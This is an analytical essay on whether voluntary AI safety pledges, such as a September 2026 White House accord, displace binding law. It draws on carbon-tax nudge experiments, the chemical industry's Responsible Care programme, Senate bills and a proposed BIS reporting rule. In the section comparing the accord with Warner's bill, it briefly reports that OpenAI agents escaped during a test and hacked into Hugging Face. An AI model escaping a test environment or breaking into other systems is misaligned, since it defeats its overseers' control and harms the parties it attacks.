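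In the first experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the tax first and others on the nudge first. The table shows the share who supported the tax, with or without the nudge.

| Comparison | Participants | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
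|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, same description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated retirement nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Changed order of decisions | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Changed order, policy school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Changed order, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

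Three of these drops, in the two repeats and the final experiment, are small enough that each could be due to chance, but the pooled effect across the environmental studies is clear, at 0.30 standard deviations. Support for the tax fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem, and not with the retirement nudge, so people weren't just avoiding a second policy. The effect also appeared outside climate policy. In one experiment, a nudge towards saving for retirement cut support for expanding social security from 59% to 41%.

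The alumni had studied public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, and just over half of all those surveyed had held a job in which they influenced policy. The alumni were no better than the public at ranking the two climate measures. On a five-point scale, they rated the nudge slightly more effective than the tax.

This mistake matters for the economic theory because people who make it can end up worse off. The campaigners in the invented example stop because the company has given them enough to make stopping worthwhile. Many of Hagmann and colleagues' participants may instead have dropped the tax because they wrongly thought the nudge was as effective. But false beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because the option of a nudge also reduced support among participants who knew the tax was more effective.

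In the last experiment, the researchers removed the effect in two ways. When they told participants that the nudge would have little impact on total emissions, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%. When they said that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes, support rose to 73%. Both figures are at least as high as the 70% among people who considered the tax first. Telling people how little the nudge would do hardly changed support for it (79%, compared with 82%).

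A government could apply the first remedy by saying what a voluntary agreement leaves undone when it announces one. The White House partly did this in 2023 when it called its AI commitments only a first step. The order of proposals also seems to matter. People who considered the tax first were no less willing to support the nudge afterwards.

All of this evidence concerns what people say about hypothetical policies. When support for a law drops by 18 percentage points, its chance of passing doesn't necessarily drop by the same amount. Legislators may ignore a small change in opinion, or a change may leave a proposal without majority support, as when support for the tax fell from 61% to 43%. The experiments also measured reactions within minutes, and nobody knows how long the effect would last during a real political campaign.

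### Responsible Care

If a voluntary programme reduces people's interest in a law, it should at least improve companies' behaviour. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has been well studied, but such an improvement is hard to find.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created the programme in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company suffered for the failings of the rest.

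Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the results with data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

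Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme, and membership did not appear to make them improve faster. In the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than other companies. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a method that relies mainly on the few that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme had no visible benefit for its members' emissions than that it did harm.

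The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and improved faster after 1990 than before. Most of that acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. Lenox later credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

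King and Lenox didn't test whether Responsible Care prevented any laws. It didn't prevent all of them, since Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act's rules on toxic pollution in 1990. But they describe one way a weak programme could reduce the pressure for regulation. When good and bad companies all adopt the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and a bad company can point to its membership after an accident. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". They could tell good companies from bad ones only because the law made companies publish their emissions.

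### Voluntary practice as a stepping stone

Voluntary measures can also make binding law more likely. They may show legislators what is practical, change which companies oppose a law, or fail so visibly that people demand something better.

Legislators can learn a lot from companies' voluntary measures. When California wrote its transparency law, for example, legislators could read existing safety frameworks instead of guessing what one might contain. King and Lenox describe similar benefits within an industry, where companies learn from each other's methods and managers begin to see a precaution as a normal part of the job. A law that requires normal practice is easier to write and to defend.

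Voluntary spending can also change companies' interests. Suppose a law would require precautions that cost each of two rivals 10. One already spends 6 on them because of a pledge, and the other spends nothing. The law would cost the first company only 4 more, but it would cost its rival the full 10. Before the pledge, the two had equal reason to oppose the law. Now the first has less reason to oppose it and may even support it, because the law would end the advantage its rival gained by not signing.

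A disappointing programme can lead to a better one. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old Responsible Care codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. This was still self-regulation, since the new rules came from the industry, but legislators can later require outside verification of this kind.

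After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear power industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute also had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its findings on a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King later gave a similar explanation for why some programmes succeed, writing that they rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and often have third parties check compliance.

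A pledge may work only while the threat of binding law remains, which is a problem for companies hoping the pledge will remove that threat. This also suggests that governments sometimes don't have to choose between voluntary and binding measures. A voluntary body can do the detailed work while the government keeps the power to punish.

The history of genetic engineering shows that a voluntary measure can be both a stepping stone to binding rules and a substitute for them. In 1974 leading American biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on safety principles at the Asilomar conference the next year, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned them into binding rules for the research it funded. Congress then considered several bills to extend such rules to private companies, but passed none. The scientists' voluntary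 restraint may have made a wider law seem less urgent.

AI laws raise a similar difficulty. The best evidence for the stepping-stone view is that several of these laws built on the companies' safety frameworks. After the veto of SB 1047, the frameworks may have rescued regulation in California by giving legislators something they could pass. But a law that copies voluntary practice can copy its weaknesses, so the frameworks may also have led legislators to settle for a milder law than they might otherwise have passed.

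### How far the analogy with pollution goes

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI companies' pledges change support for AI laws. The claim that they do is based on analogy, mainly with environmental policy, and AI differs in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker.

There are only a few frontier developers, so getting all of them to sign the same pledge is easier than it would be in an industry with 1,500 companies. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that a pledge signed by every developer would be especially effective at reducing demand for a law. The public also has no equivalent of the emissions data that exposed Responsible Care. As the scores for the White House commitments showed, outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company has kept its word. That makes it easier for people to overrate a weak promise, though it might also lead them to discount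 it heavily.

On the other hand, a carbon tax makes driving and heating more expensive, but most of the direct cost of an AI safety law would fall on companies, so voters may have less reason to look for a painless alternative to one. The carbon tax experiments give only mixed support to this idea. Offering to cut other taxes removed the effect of the nudge, but stressing how much the tax would hurt didn't make the effect larger.

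AI also changes faster than chemical manufacturing. A two-year delay in regulating a solvent may do limited harm, but the most capable AI models could advance several generations in that time. This makes the delays in Egorov and Harstad's model more harmful. But fast change also makes it harder to write a good law early, so what legislators learn from voluntary practice is more useful.

The last difference is that most AI pledges involve little that a company can't undo. The theory predicts that companies will do less as the threat of law weakens. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause fits this prediction, since the company mentioned slow federal progress on safety. But it gave other reasons too, so this is at most weak evidence that the theory applies.

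### Telling displacement from a stepping stone

The absence of a law is weak evidence that voluntary pledges prevented one, because most bills fail whether or not companies have made pledges. What legislators and companies do after a pledge is better evidence.

| What to look at | If the pledge displaces law | If the pledge is a stepping stone |
|---|---|---|
| Bills on the same subject | Sponsors drop them, or opponents cite the pledge as a reason to vote no | Sponsors copy the pledge's terms and add penalties |
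| Signers' lobbying | They oppose a law that would bind them to their own promises | They support it, or at least stop opposing it |
| Strictness of later laws | Weaker than bills that had a fair chance before the pledge | At least as strict as those bills |
| Precautions when the threat of law fades | Companies cut back | Companies carry on much as before |

Bills on other subjects provide a comparison, as the retirement nudge did in the experiments. Suppose AI companies pledge to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If bills on testing then stall while bills on chatbots and children keep advancing, the pledge becomes a more likely explanation than a general loss of interest in AI. The evidence would be stronger if both kinds of bill had been advancing equally well before the pledge. Lobbying records would also help, since a company can praise regulation in public while its trade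 association works against the bill.

Each of these signs could have other explanations. A company might cut its precautions because of a new competitor, or oppose a bill because of a badly drafted clause. Lyon's point about weak agreements also applies, since governments may seek pledges on the subjects where they already expect legislation to fail.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators' staff and voters about an AI pledge, then describe a specific AI bill on the same subject to everyone and ask whether they support it. Some of the half told about the pledge could also learn what it leaves out and how well companies have kept earlier ones. If hearing only about the pledge lowered support for the bill, and hearing the rest restored it, AI pledges would be working much like the energy nudge. If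 hearing only about the pledge raised support, perhaps by making the bill's demands look reasonable, that would favour the stepping-stone view.

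## Did the September 2026 accord displace binding law?

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the accord at the White House, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have put the leading AI developers under a federal safety board. A federal AI law had faced serious obstacles well before the signing, so the shared date does not by itself show that the accord displaced the bill. The order of events helps to show what the accord could have caused.

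### What the companies signed

The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though reporters also called it an accord or a pact. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon did not sign, though *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Amazon's Jeff Bezos also had lunch with Trump that day.

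The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four layers of oversight, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
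2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Free Press Journal says the document "mandates" these layers, which is too strong for a voluntary commitment with no announced means of enforcement. Trump did say that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and he suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An overseer with no power to punish could still embarrass a company that broke its word. But Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA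 and, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to act on a broken promise.

The accord also sets no outside standard for the audits. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks accounts against rules that the company didn't write. An AI developer with modest controls could apparently pass this audit as long as they worked as designed. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution makes a similar objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies can decide how much oversight they will have and what it will cover.

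The signers didn't present the accord as a complete answer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that how to address AI's risks was still under discussion. According to the accord's text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws or regulations. Taken at face value, these statements make the accord a step toward further measures, though the word "may" doesn't commit any signer to supporting a law.

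### The bills before the Senate

The bill Cruz blocked, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set mandatory technical standards and security controls for developers. Its sponsor, Mark Warner, is a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The table compares the bill with the accord.

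| | September 2026 accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each company | AI Safety Board |
| Outside scrutiny | An independent auditor or evaluator working with the company | The board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| When something goes wrong | The company fixes it, and a committee of its board oversees this | The company also reports it to the government within 30 days, or 72 hours if it is an imminent threat to national security |
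| Enforcement | None announced | Standards are enforceable |

The difference would have mattered in some respects in a case like the escape of OpenAI's agents. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its models' security months before the agents hacked into Hugging Face. Under the accord, a board committee might have heard those concerns and acted on them. Warner's 45 days of access might not have helped, because the agents escaped during a test, and a company can run dangerous tests long before it plans a release. But the board could have set rules for isolating test agents, and OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by a deadline. The accord's internal controls and the bill's external ones could also have worked together, since a developer needs good monitoring to know when it has something to report.

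The binding proposal with the best prospects was a bipartisan bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Cruz was negotiating it with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft included a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and a power to block models. The bill would have gone much further than the accord, under which nobody outside a company can stop a release. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana had a narrower bill for shutting down AI systems in an emergency.

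Another bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have required the Energy Department to test advanced models. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He was treating the informal testing as a stepping stone to binding law.

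### The order of events

Most of the bad news for these bills came before people began to expect the accord. If the accord had displaced them, their prospects should have worsened after that.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Warner proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models |
| 11 September | Semafor reports disagreements in the bipartisan Senate talks |
| 14 September | Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president |
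| 15 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson says companies can regulate themselves, and announces a White House meeting with AI leaders |
| Mid-September | Opponents block Kennedy's bill |
| 29 September, early morning | Semafor reports that the bipartisan talks are at a standstill |
| 29 September, later | Cruz blocks Warner's bill, and the White House publishes the accord |
| 30 September | Cruz blocks a bill on AI deepfakes |

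The bipartisan talks matter most because they were the most likely route to a law. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Four days later, Thune wondered aloud whether the bill would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, said he saw no AI proposal close to a vote. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that, by the morning of the signing, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying no committee would act before the November election. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said the delay frustrated him.

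Johnson announced the White House meeting two weeks in advance, so senators could have put less effort into the talks, expecting the companies to promise something. The dates can't rule this out. But the disagreements Gold reported came before Johnson's announcement, and they are enough to explain why the talks stalled. Kennedy's bill also failed without any accord to replace it.

The dates are less decisive for Warner's bill, which failed on the day of the signing. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly but fails if a single senator objects. Every senator is then a veto player, a person whose refusal is enough to stop a proposal. Roll Call gives Cruz's reasons:

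- The bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges".
- A federal standard for advanced AI must also deal with the growing number of different state laws.
- The United States is in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress shouldn't legislate hastily or without involving both parties.

None of these reasons depends on the accord. Cruz could hardly have cited its text, since the White House published it later that day, but he could have said that the Senate should wait for the companies' promises. The reasons he gave fit positions he already held, such as his support for overriding state AI laws, which went back about two years. The complaint about haste has some force, because Warner's bill was so new that it didn't yet have a number. But *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) shows that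 Warner had proposed compulsory testing in July, which gave the Senate more than two months to consider the basic idea.

It is also hard to tell how close a bill was to passing when all we know is that a request for unanimous consent failed. Ninety-nine senators might have supported it, or only a few. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, but members could believe that and still oppose his bill. The accord displaced the bill only if Cruz would have let it through without the accord, and nothing he said suggests he would have.

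### Did the accord fill a gap?

If Congress was deadlocked anyway, the accord may have given the public something when it would otherwise have had nothing. Duball calls the accord a "stopgap" for federal legislation. This reading is the most favourable to the companies and the White House, and it has some serious support.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Narayanan pointed out that companies also innovate in making their models safer and more secure.

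Some Republicans also saw self-regulation as a first step. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina senator who rejected Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax", wanted the industry to work out its own rules, perhaps with some kind of certification, and said that Congress could codify some of them. The accord fits that plan fairly well. If the six companies hire auditors and learn which checks find real problems, Congress will have a better model for legislation than a list of good intentions. But Tillis was about to retire, so someone else would have to push Congress to codify the rules.

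How much the accord gains depends on how much of it was new. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had already committed to them. The accord may still add a good deal where a company had no outside auditor or its safety staff couldn't reach the board.

Critics doubt that the companies will take even the new steps seriously. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked the Senate whether companies preparing for enormous stock market flotations would regulate themselves instead of maximising their value. Investors may want good safety controls, since a company that causes a disaster could lose a lot of money. But they care less about harm that the company won't have to pay for, and they might resent an auditor who delays a profitable model. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern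 California, was also sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improved.

Even without the accord, frontier developers faced some binding law. California and New York already had transparency laws for them, and existing law gave victims some chance of compensation. Duball reports a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, based on a computer fraud law. The right baseline for the accord therefore includes these state laws and the lawsuits, but probably not a federal AI safety law in September 2026.

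### The same opposition to regulation

A third explanation is that the accord and the absence of a binding law had a common cause. Trump and Johnson's opposition to regulation could have both stopped the bills and led the administration to prefer a voluntary agreement. In that case, there would have been no binding law even without the accord. Lyon's model of weak environmental agreements describes a similar situation.

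Trump and Johnson already favoured this approach before the meeting, and the accord put it into writing. On 14 September Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The next day Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He also warned that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's own warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

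On 30 September, Cruz also blocked a bill from the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The accord's four layers address dangerous capabilities and models that hack into other systems, so they do not replace a right to sue over a fake video. Even if Cruz blocked Warner's bill because the accord had made it unnecessary, that would not explain why he blocked Blackburn's. A general reluctance to regulate AI by law might explain both, but two objections from one senator are a small sample, and he may have had separate reasons for each.

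The Senate was deadlocked partly by opposition to regulation and partly because people who wanted some law disagreed about which one. Cruz said he wanted a law on catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and stronger safeguards, and she opposed a light-touch law and a weak federal standard that would override state laws. She wasn't part of the negotiations at that point, but her objections show that a bill could lose support by being too weak as well as too strict.

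Opposition to regulation also doesn't explain why there was an accord at all, since a president who thought AI fears were a hoax could have done nothing. Rugaber and colleagues say the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, which had grown after a series of hacking incidents and warnings from the industry. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress passed safeguards. Public pressure probably led the White House to act, and its dislike of regulation probably led it to choose a voluntary accord.

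The September bills were in trouble whatever the companies did, but the accord could still have displaced law in a weaker sense, by relieving some of the public pressure that a later bill needed. Without the accord, that pressure might have faded after the election, or Congress might have come under more pressure to act.

### What the accord could still displace

Cruz said a committee could take up the bipartisan bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Schatz also wanted the Senate to work on AI then. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), and House members made new proposals in November. So the accord did not end interest in a law, but it might still reduce the chance that one passes.

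The best evidence of displacement came from Johnson on the day of the signing. Roll Call reports that he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review instead of describing the legislation he would like to see. He promised only that lawmakers would keep assessing and deliberating. An opponent of legislation was using the pledge as a reason to be patient, which is one of the signs of displacement. The evidence would be stronger if he had supported a bill in August. But he had said much the same two weeks earlier, before there was a pledge to cite, so the accord gave him a better argument without changing his mind. The accord could still influence undecided colleagues.

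Even a small drop in the chance of a strong law could matter if the accord itself adds little. In the earlier invented example, a strong law was worth 20 to the public and a light measure 3. Suppose the accord is worth only 1, because the companies were already taking many of its steps. If a strong law has a 5% chance of passing, the public can't end up worse off, because that whole chance is worth only 1, the same as the accord. This may describe the weeks before the election. But suppose the chance of a strong law over the next few years is 30%. By the same calculation as before, the break-even point is about 26.3%, so the public would be worse off if the accord reduced the law's chance by more than about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 in the original example.

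The companies may have signed with a future Congress in mind. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported three days after the signing that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. In economic models of self-regulation, companies do more voluntarily when they think a law has become more likely, so the prospect of a new majority could have given them a reason to sign. But they had other reasons too. The president had invited them, the public was frightened, and a promise that requires little is worth making even if no law is coming. We therefore can't infer much from their signing about whether they hoped to prevent a law.

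How the signers respond to attempts to write the accord into law should reveal more. Senators could write a short bill that copied the four layers, named an agency to receive the auditors' reports and set a penalty for companies that didn't comply. A company that was keeping its promises should find such a bill fairly easy to support, though it might still object to a particular clause or ask Congress to override state laws in return. If the signers opposed every version, or if party leaders refused to hold a vote on the grounds that the companies were already policing themselves, the case that the accord displaced binding law would be much stronger than it was in September.

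## What does reporting on AI models cost, and what does it buy?

A reporting requirement is probably the best candidate for an AI policy that costs almost nothing. Unlike the September 2026 accord, it is legally binding, but it only requires companies to tell the government what they are doing, and they can still build and sell whatever they like. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed such a rule for the most advanced models. The rule never took effect, but BIS published an estimate of the work involved, and companies and campaigners commented on the proposal.

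### The proposed rule

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information about powerful AI models. BIS began with a one-off compulsory survey in January 2024. The rule it proposed that September, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have made reporting continuous. It covered American companies, organisations and individuals that did either of these things or planned to within six months:

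- train a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations
- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of more than 10²⁰ operations per second

The figure of 10²⁶ is a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. On the rough assumption that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could do the same work in under 12 days if it ran at its theoretical maximum.

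A company above either threshold would have had to follow these steps:

1. Email BIS every quarter with a list of the relevant activities it planned for the next six months.
2. Answer all the questions BIS sent back within 30 days.
3. Correct an incomplete answer within 14 days, and answer any request for clarification within seven.
4. Once it had nothing more to report, confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

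The questions had to cover the company's training plans, the ownership and protection of its model weights, and the results of its red-teaming. BIS could add others. Companies that didn't comply could face civil and criminal penalties (Bullock 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*).

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department eventually abandoned the proposed rule. A proposed rule has no legal force, and the January 2024 survey came more than seven months before this one was proposed, though Winter and Bullock write that the government had collected information "pursuant to" the rule. No company ever had to file a quarterly report under it, so its actual burden is unknown.

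### One email or 333 hours

Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending "one email" every few months. That fits the first step well but leaves out the questions, which would have taken most of the work.

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If there were 15, they would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's full-time work. This is the lowest average consistent with BIS's estimates, because the same 5,000 hours split among five companies would be 1,000 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum for each company.

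BIS didn't convert these hours into money. The table uses an assumed cost of $100 to $300 per hour for engineers, managers and lawyers, including overheads. It also shows how the total cost would change if BIS had underestimated the hours.

| Work required | Hours per company | Cost per company at $100 an hour | Cost per company at $300 an hour | Total for 15 companies at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
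| BIS estimate | 333 | $33,000 | $100,000 | $1.5 million |
| Three times the estimate | 1,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $4.5 million |
| Ten times the estimate | 3,333 | $333,000 | $1 million | $15 million |

The trade associations thought BIS's estimate was too low, and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called it a vast underestimate. The Chamber said each report would involve the teams that run the computers, build the models and test them, as well as lawyers and the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. This is a reasonable point, since getting five departments to agree on a document takes longer than writing it. But neither association offered its own figure, and both had an interest in making the burden sound heavy.

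Even the highest figure in the table, $1 million per company, is less than 1% of the cost of the $140 million training run. Many answers would repeat material that companies already had, and a company with no changes since its last report could say so. "One email" is a poor description of the rule, but Winter and Bullock seem right that the paperwork would hardly have slowed anyone down.

### What the companies accepted and what they wanted changed

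According to Bullock, none of the leading AI companies that commented on the rule objected to compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI also wanted BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

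This is good evidence that the companies could tolerate the rule, but weaker evidence that they wanted it. The president had already ordered the Commerce Department to require reports, so a company had more to gain by asking for better terms than by opposing the requirement altogether.

The trade associations made similar requests. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. It also wanted BIS to let companies confirm that a previously reported cluster was still running, without describing it again. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wanted companies to be able to explain their answers. For instance, it thought BIS should ask whether a company had the right safeguards in place instead of focusing on whether it would "pause" development.

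Some of these changes would have had no downside for the government. A secure website is better than email for everyone, and nobody benefits from reading the same description of a cluster four times a year. Less frequent reporting, however, would have reduced the benefit as well as the burden. Suppose companies reported once a year, in April, and still had to cover only their plans for the next six months. A company could decide in May to do a training run, finish it in December and first report it the following April. Under the quarterly schedule, it would have had to report the plan in July. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that even quarterly reports might miss sudden breakthroughs, and suggested that BIS request extra reports when needed.

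Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source AI, suggested that BIS also ask about training data and the results of tests for bias, and that it share with other developers what it learned about security flaws. Mozilla also wanted some duties to be clearer, and asked what the rule would require of a programmer who contributed to an open-source model in their free time. Such a person might not know who started the project or whether it would ever reach the threshold.

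### Costs that don't show up in the hours

The reports would be valuable to a thief because they would describe how each leading company protected its model weights, what dangerous abilities it had found and what it planned to train next. The law restricted publication of this information, but that would not prevent theft. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held data and objected to the use of email. If a company emails an encrypted file and then emails the password, anyone who gets into the inbox can decrypt the file.

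Suppose that a leak would cost a company $100 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 million a year, as much as the highest estimate of the paperwork's cost. These figures are invented, but they show that a modest risk of a leak could cost more than writing the reports. Better security would reduce the expected loss, so the companies' requests for it deserve more weight than their complaints about the hours spent on reporting.

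Compute thresholds can also go out of date. Winter and Bullock's DeepSeek example concerns the cost cutoff in SB 1047, so the BIS rule needs a separate calculation. DeepSeek reported that its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's model, or roughly 3% of the BIS threshold. The rule wouldn't have covered a Chinese company, but an equally efficient American one could have trained a similar model without telling BIS, unless its computing cluster was large enough to require a report.

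The threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models are well behind the most capable ones. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Mozilla wanted BIS to review its thresholds every six months. Reviews would help, but they only let the agency adjust the number, and no number will work well if computation becomes a poor guide to what a model can do.

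Companies also need to know which operations to count. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and another 6 × 10²⁵ to improve it with human feedback, only the total is above the threshold. BIS defined training to include both stages but did not clearly say whether a company had to add them together. CCIA complained that the definition of a "training run" was unclear, and both it and SIIA wanted BIS to adopt a common method of counting.

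The cost to new entrants is easier to exaggerate. SIIA worried that a start-up might need the same 333 hours as Google, with far fewer people to do the work. But a start-up that can spend $140 million on a training run can also afford $100,000 for reports. Mozilla raised a stronger objection, that a start-up with an idea for a very large model but no money to build it might not realise it had a "planned" activity to report. BIS could have fixed this by requiring reports only after a company had secured the funding or the computers.

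Finally, BIS would need people to read the reports. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would send 60 sets of answers a year. If each took an expert two weeks to study, BIS would need about 4,800 hours of reading, nearly as many as it expected the companies to spend writing. Fewer than three full-time employees could do this, but they would have to understand AI well enough to notice a weak test or a missing result. SIIA also feared that broad questions would produce so much data that the useful information would be hard to find.

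BIS may not have had such people to spare. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) describes a letter in which the advocacy group ARI cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that by January 2026, the bureau's processing times for export licences had risen to their highest level in more than 30 years. Both facts suggest that BIS was already struggling with its existing work, though neither measures its expertise in AI. When pressed in July 2026 on whether BIS had done its own analysis of a model's risks, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that this work belonged to CAISI, S&P Global reported. A future rule could send the reports directly to CAISI.

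### Making later regulation easier

Reports give the government some of what it needs to regulate AI later. For someone who opposes AI regulation, that may be a bigger drawback than paperwork or leaks. *AI Models and Computing Clusters Reporting* (2024), by the law firm Dorsey, explains that the rule would not restrict anything by itself but that the information could lead to further regulation. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, says the government would get advance notice of activities whose export it might want to restrict.

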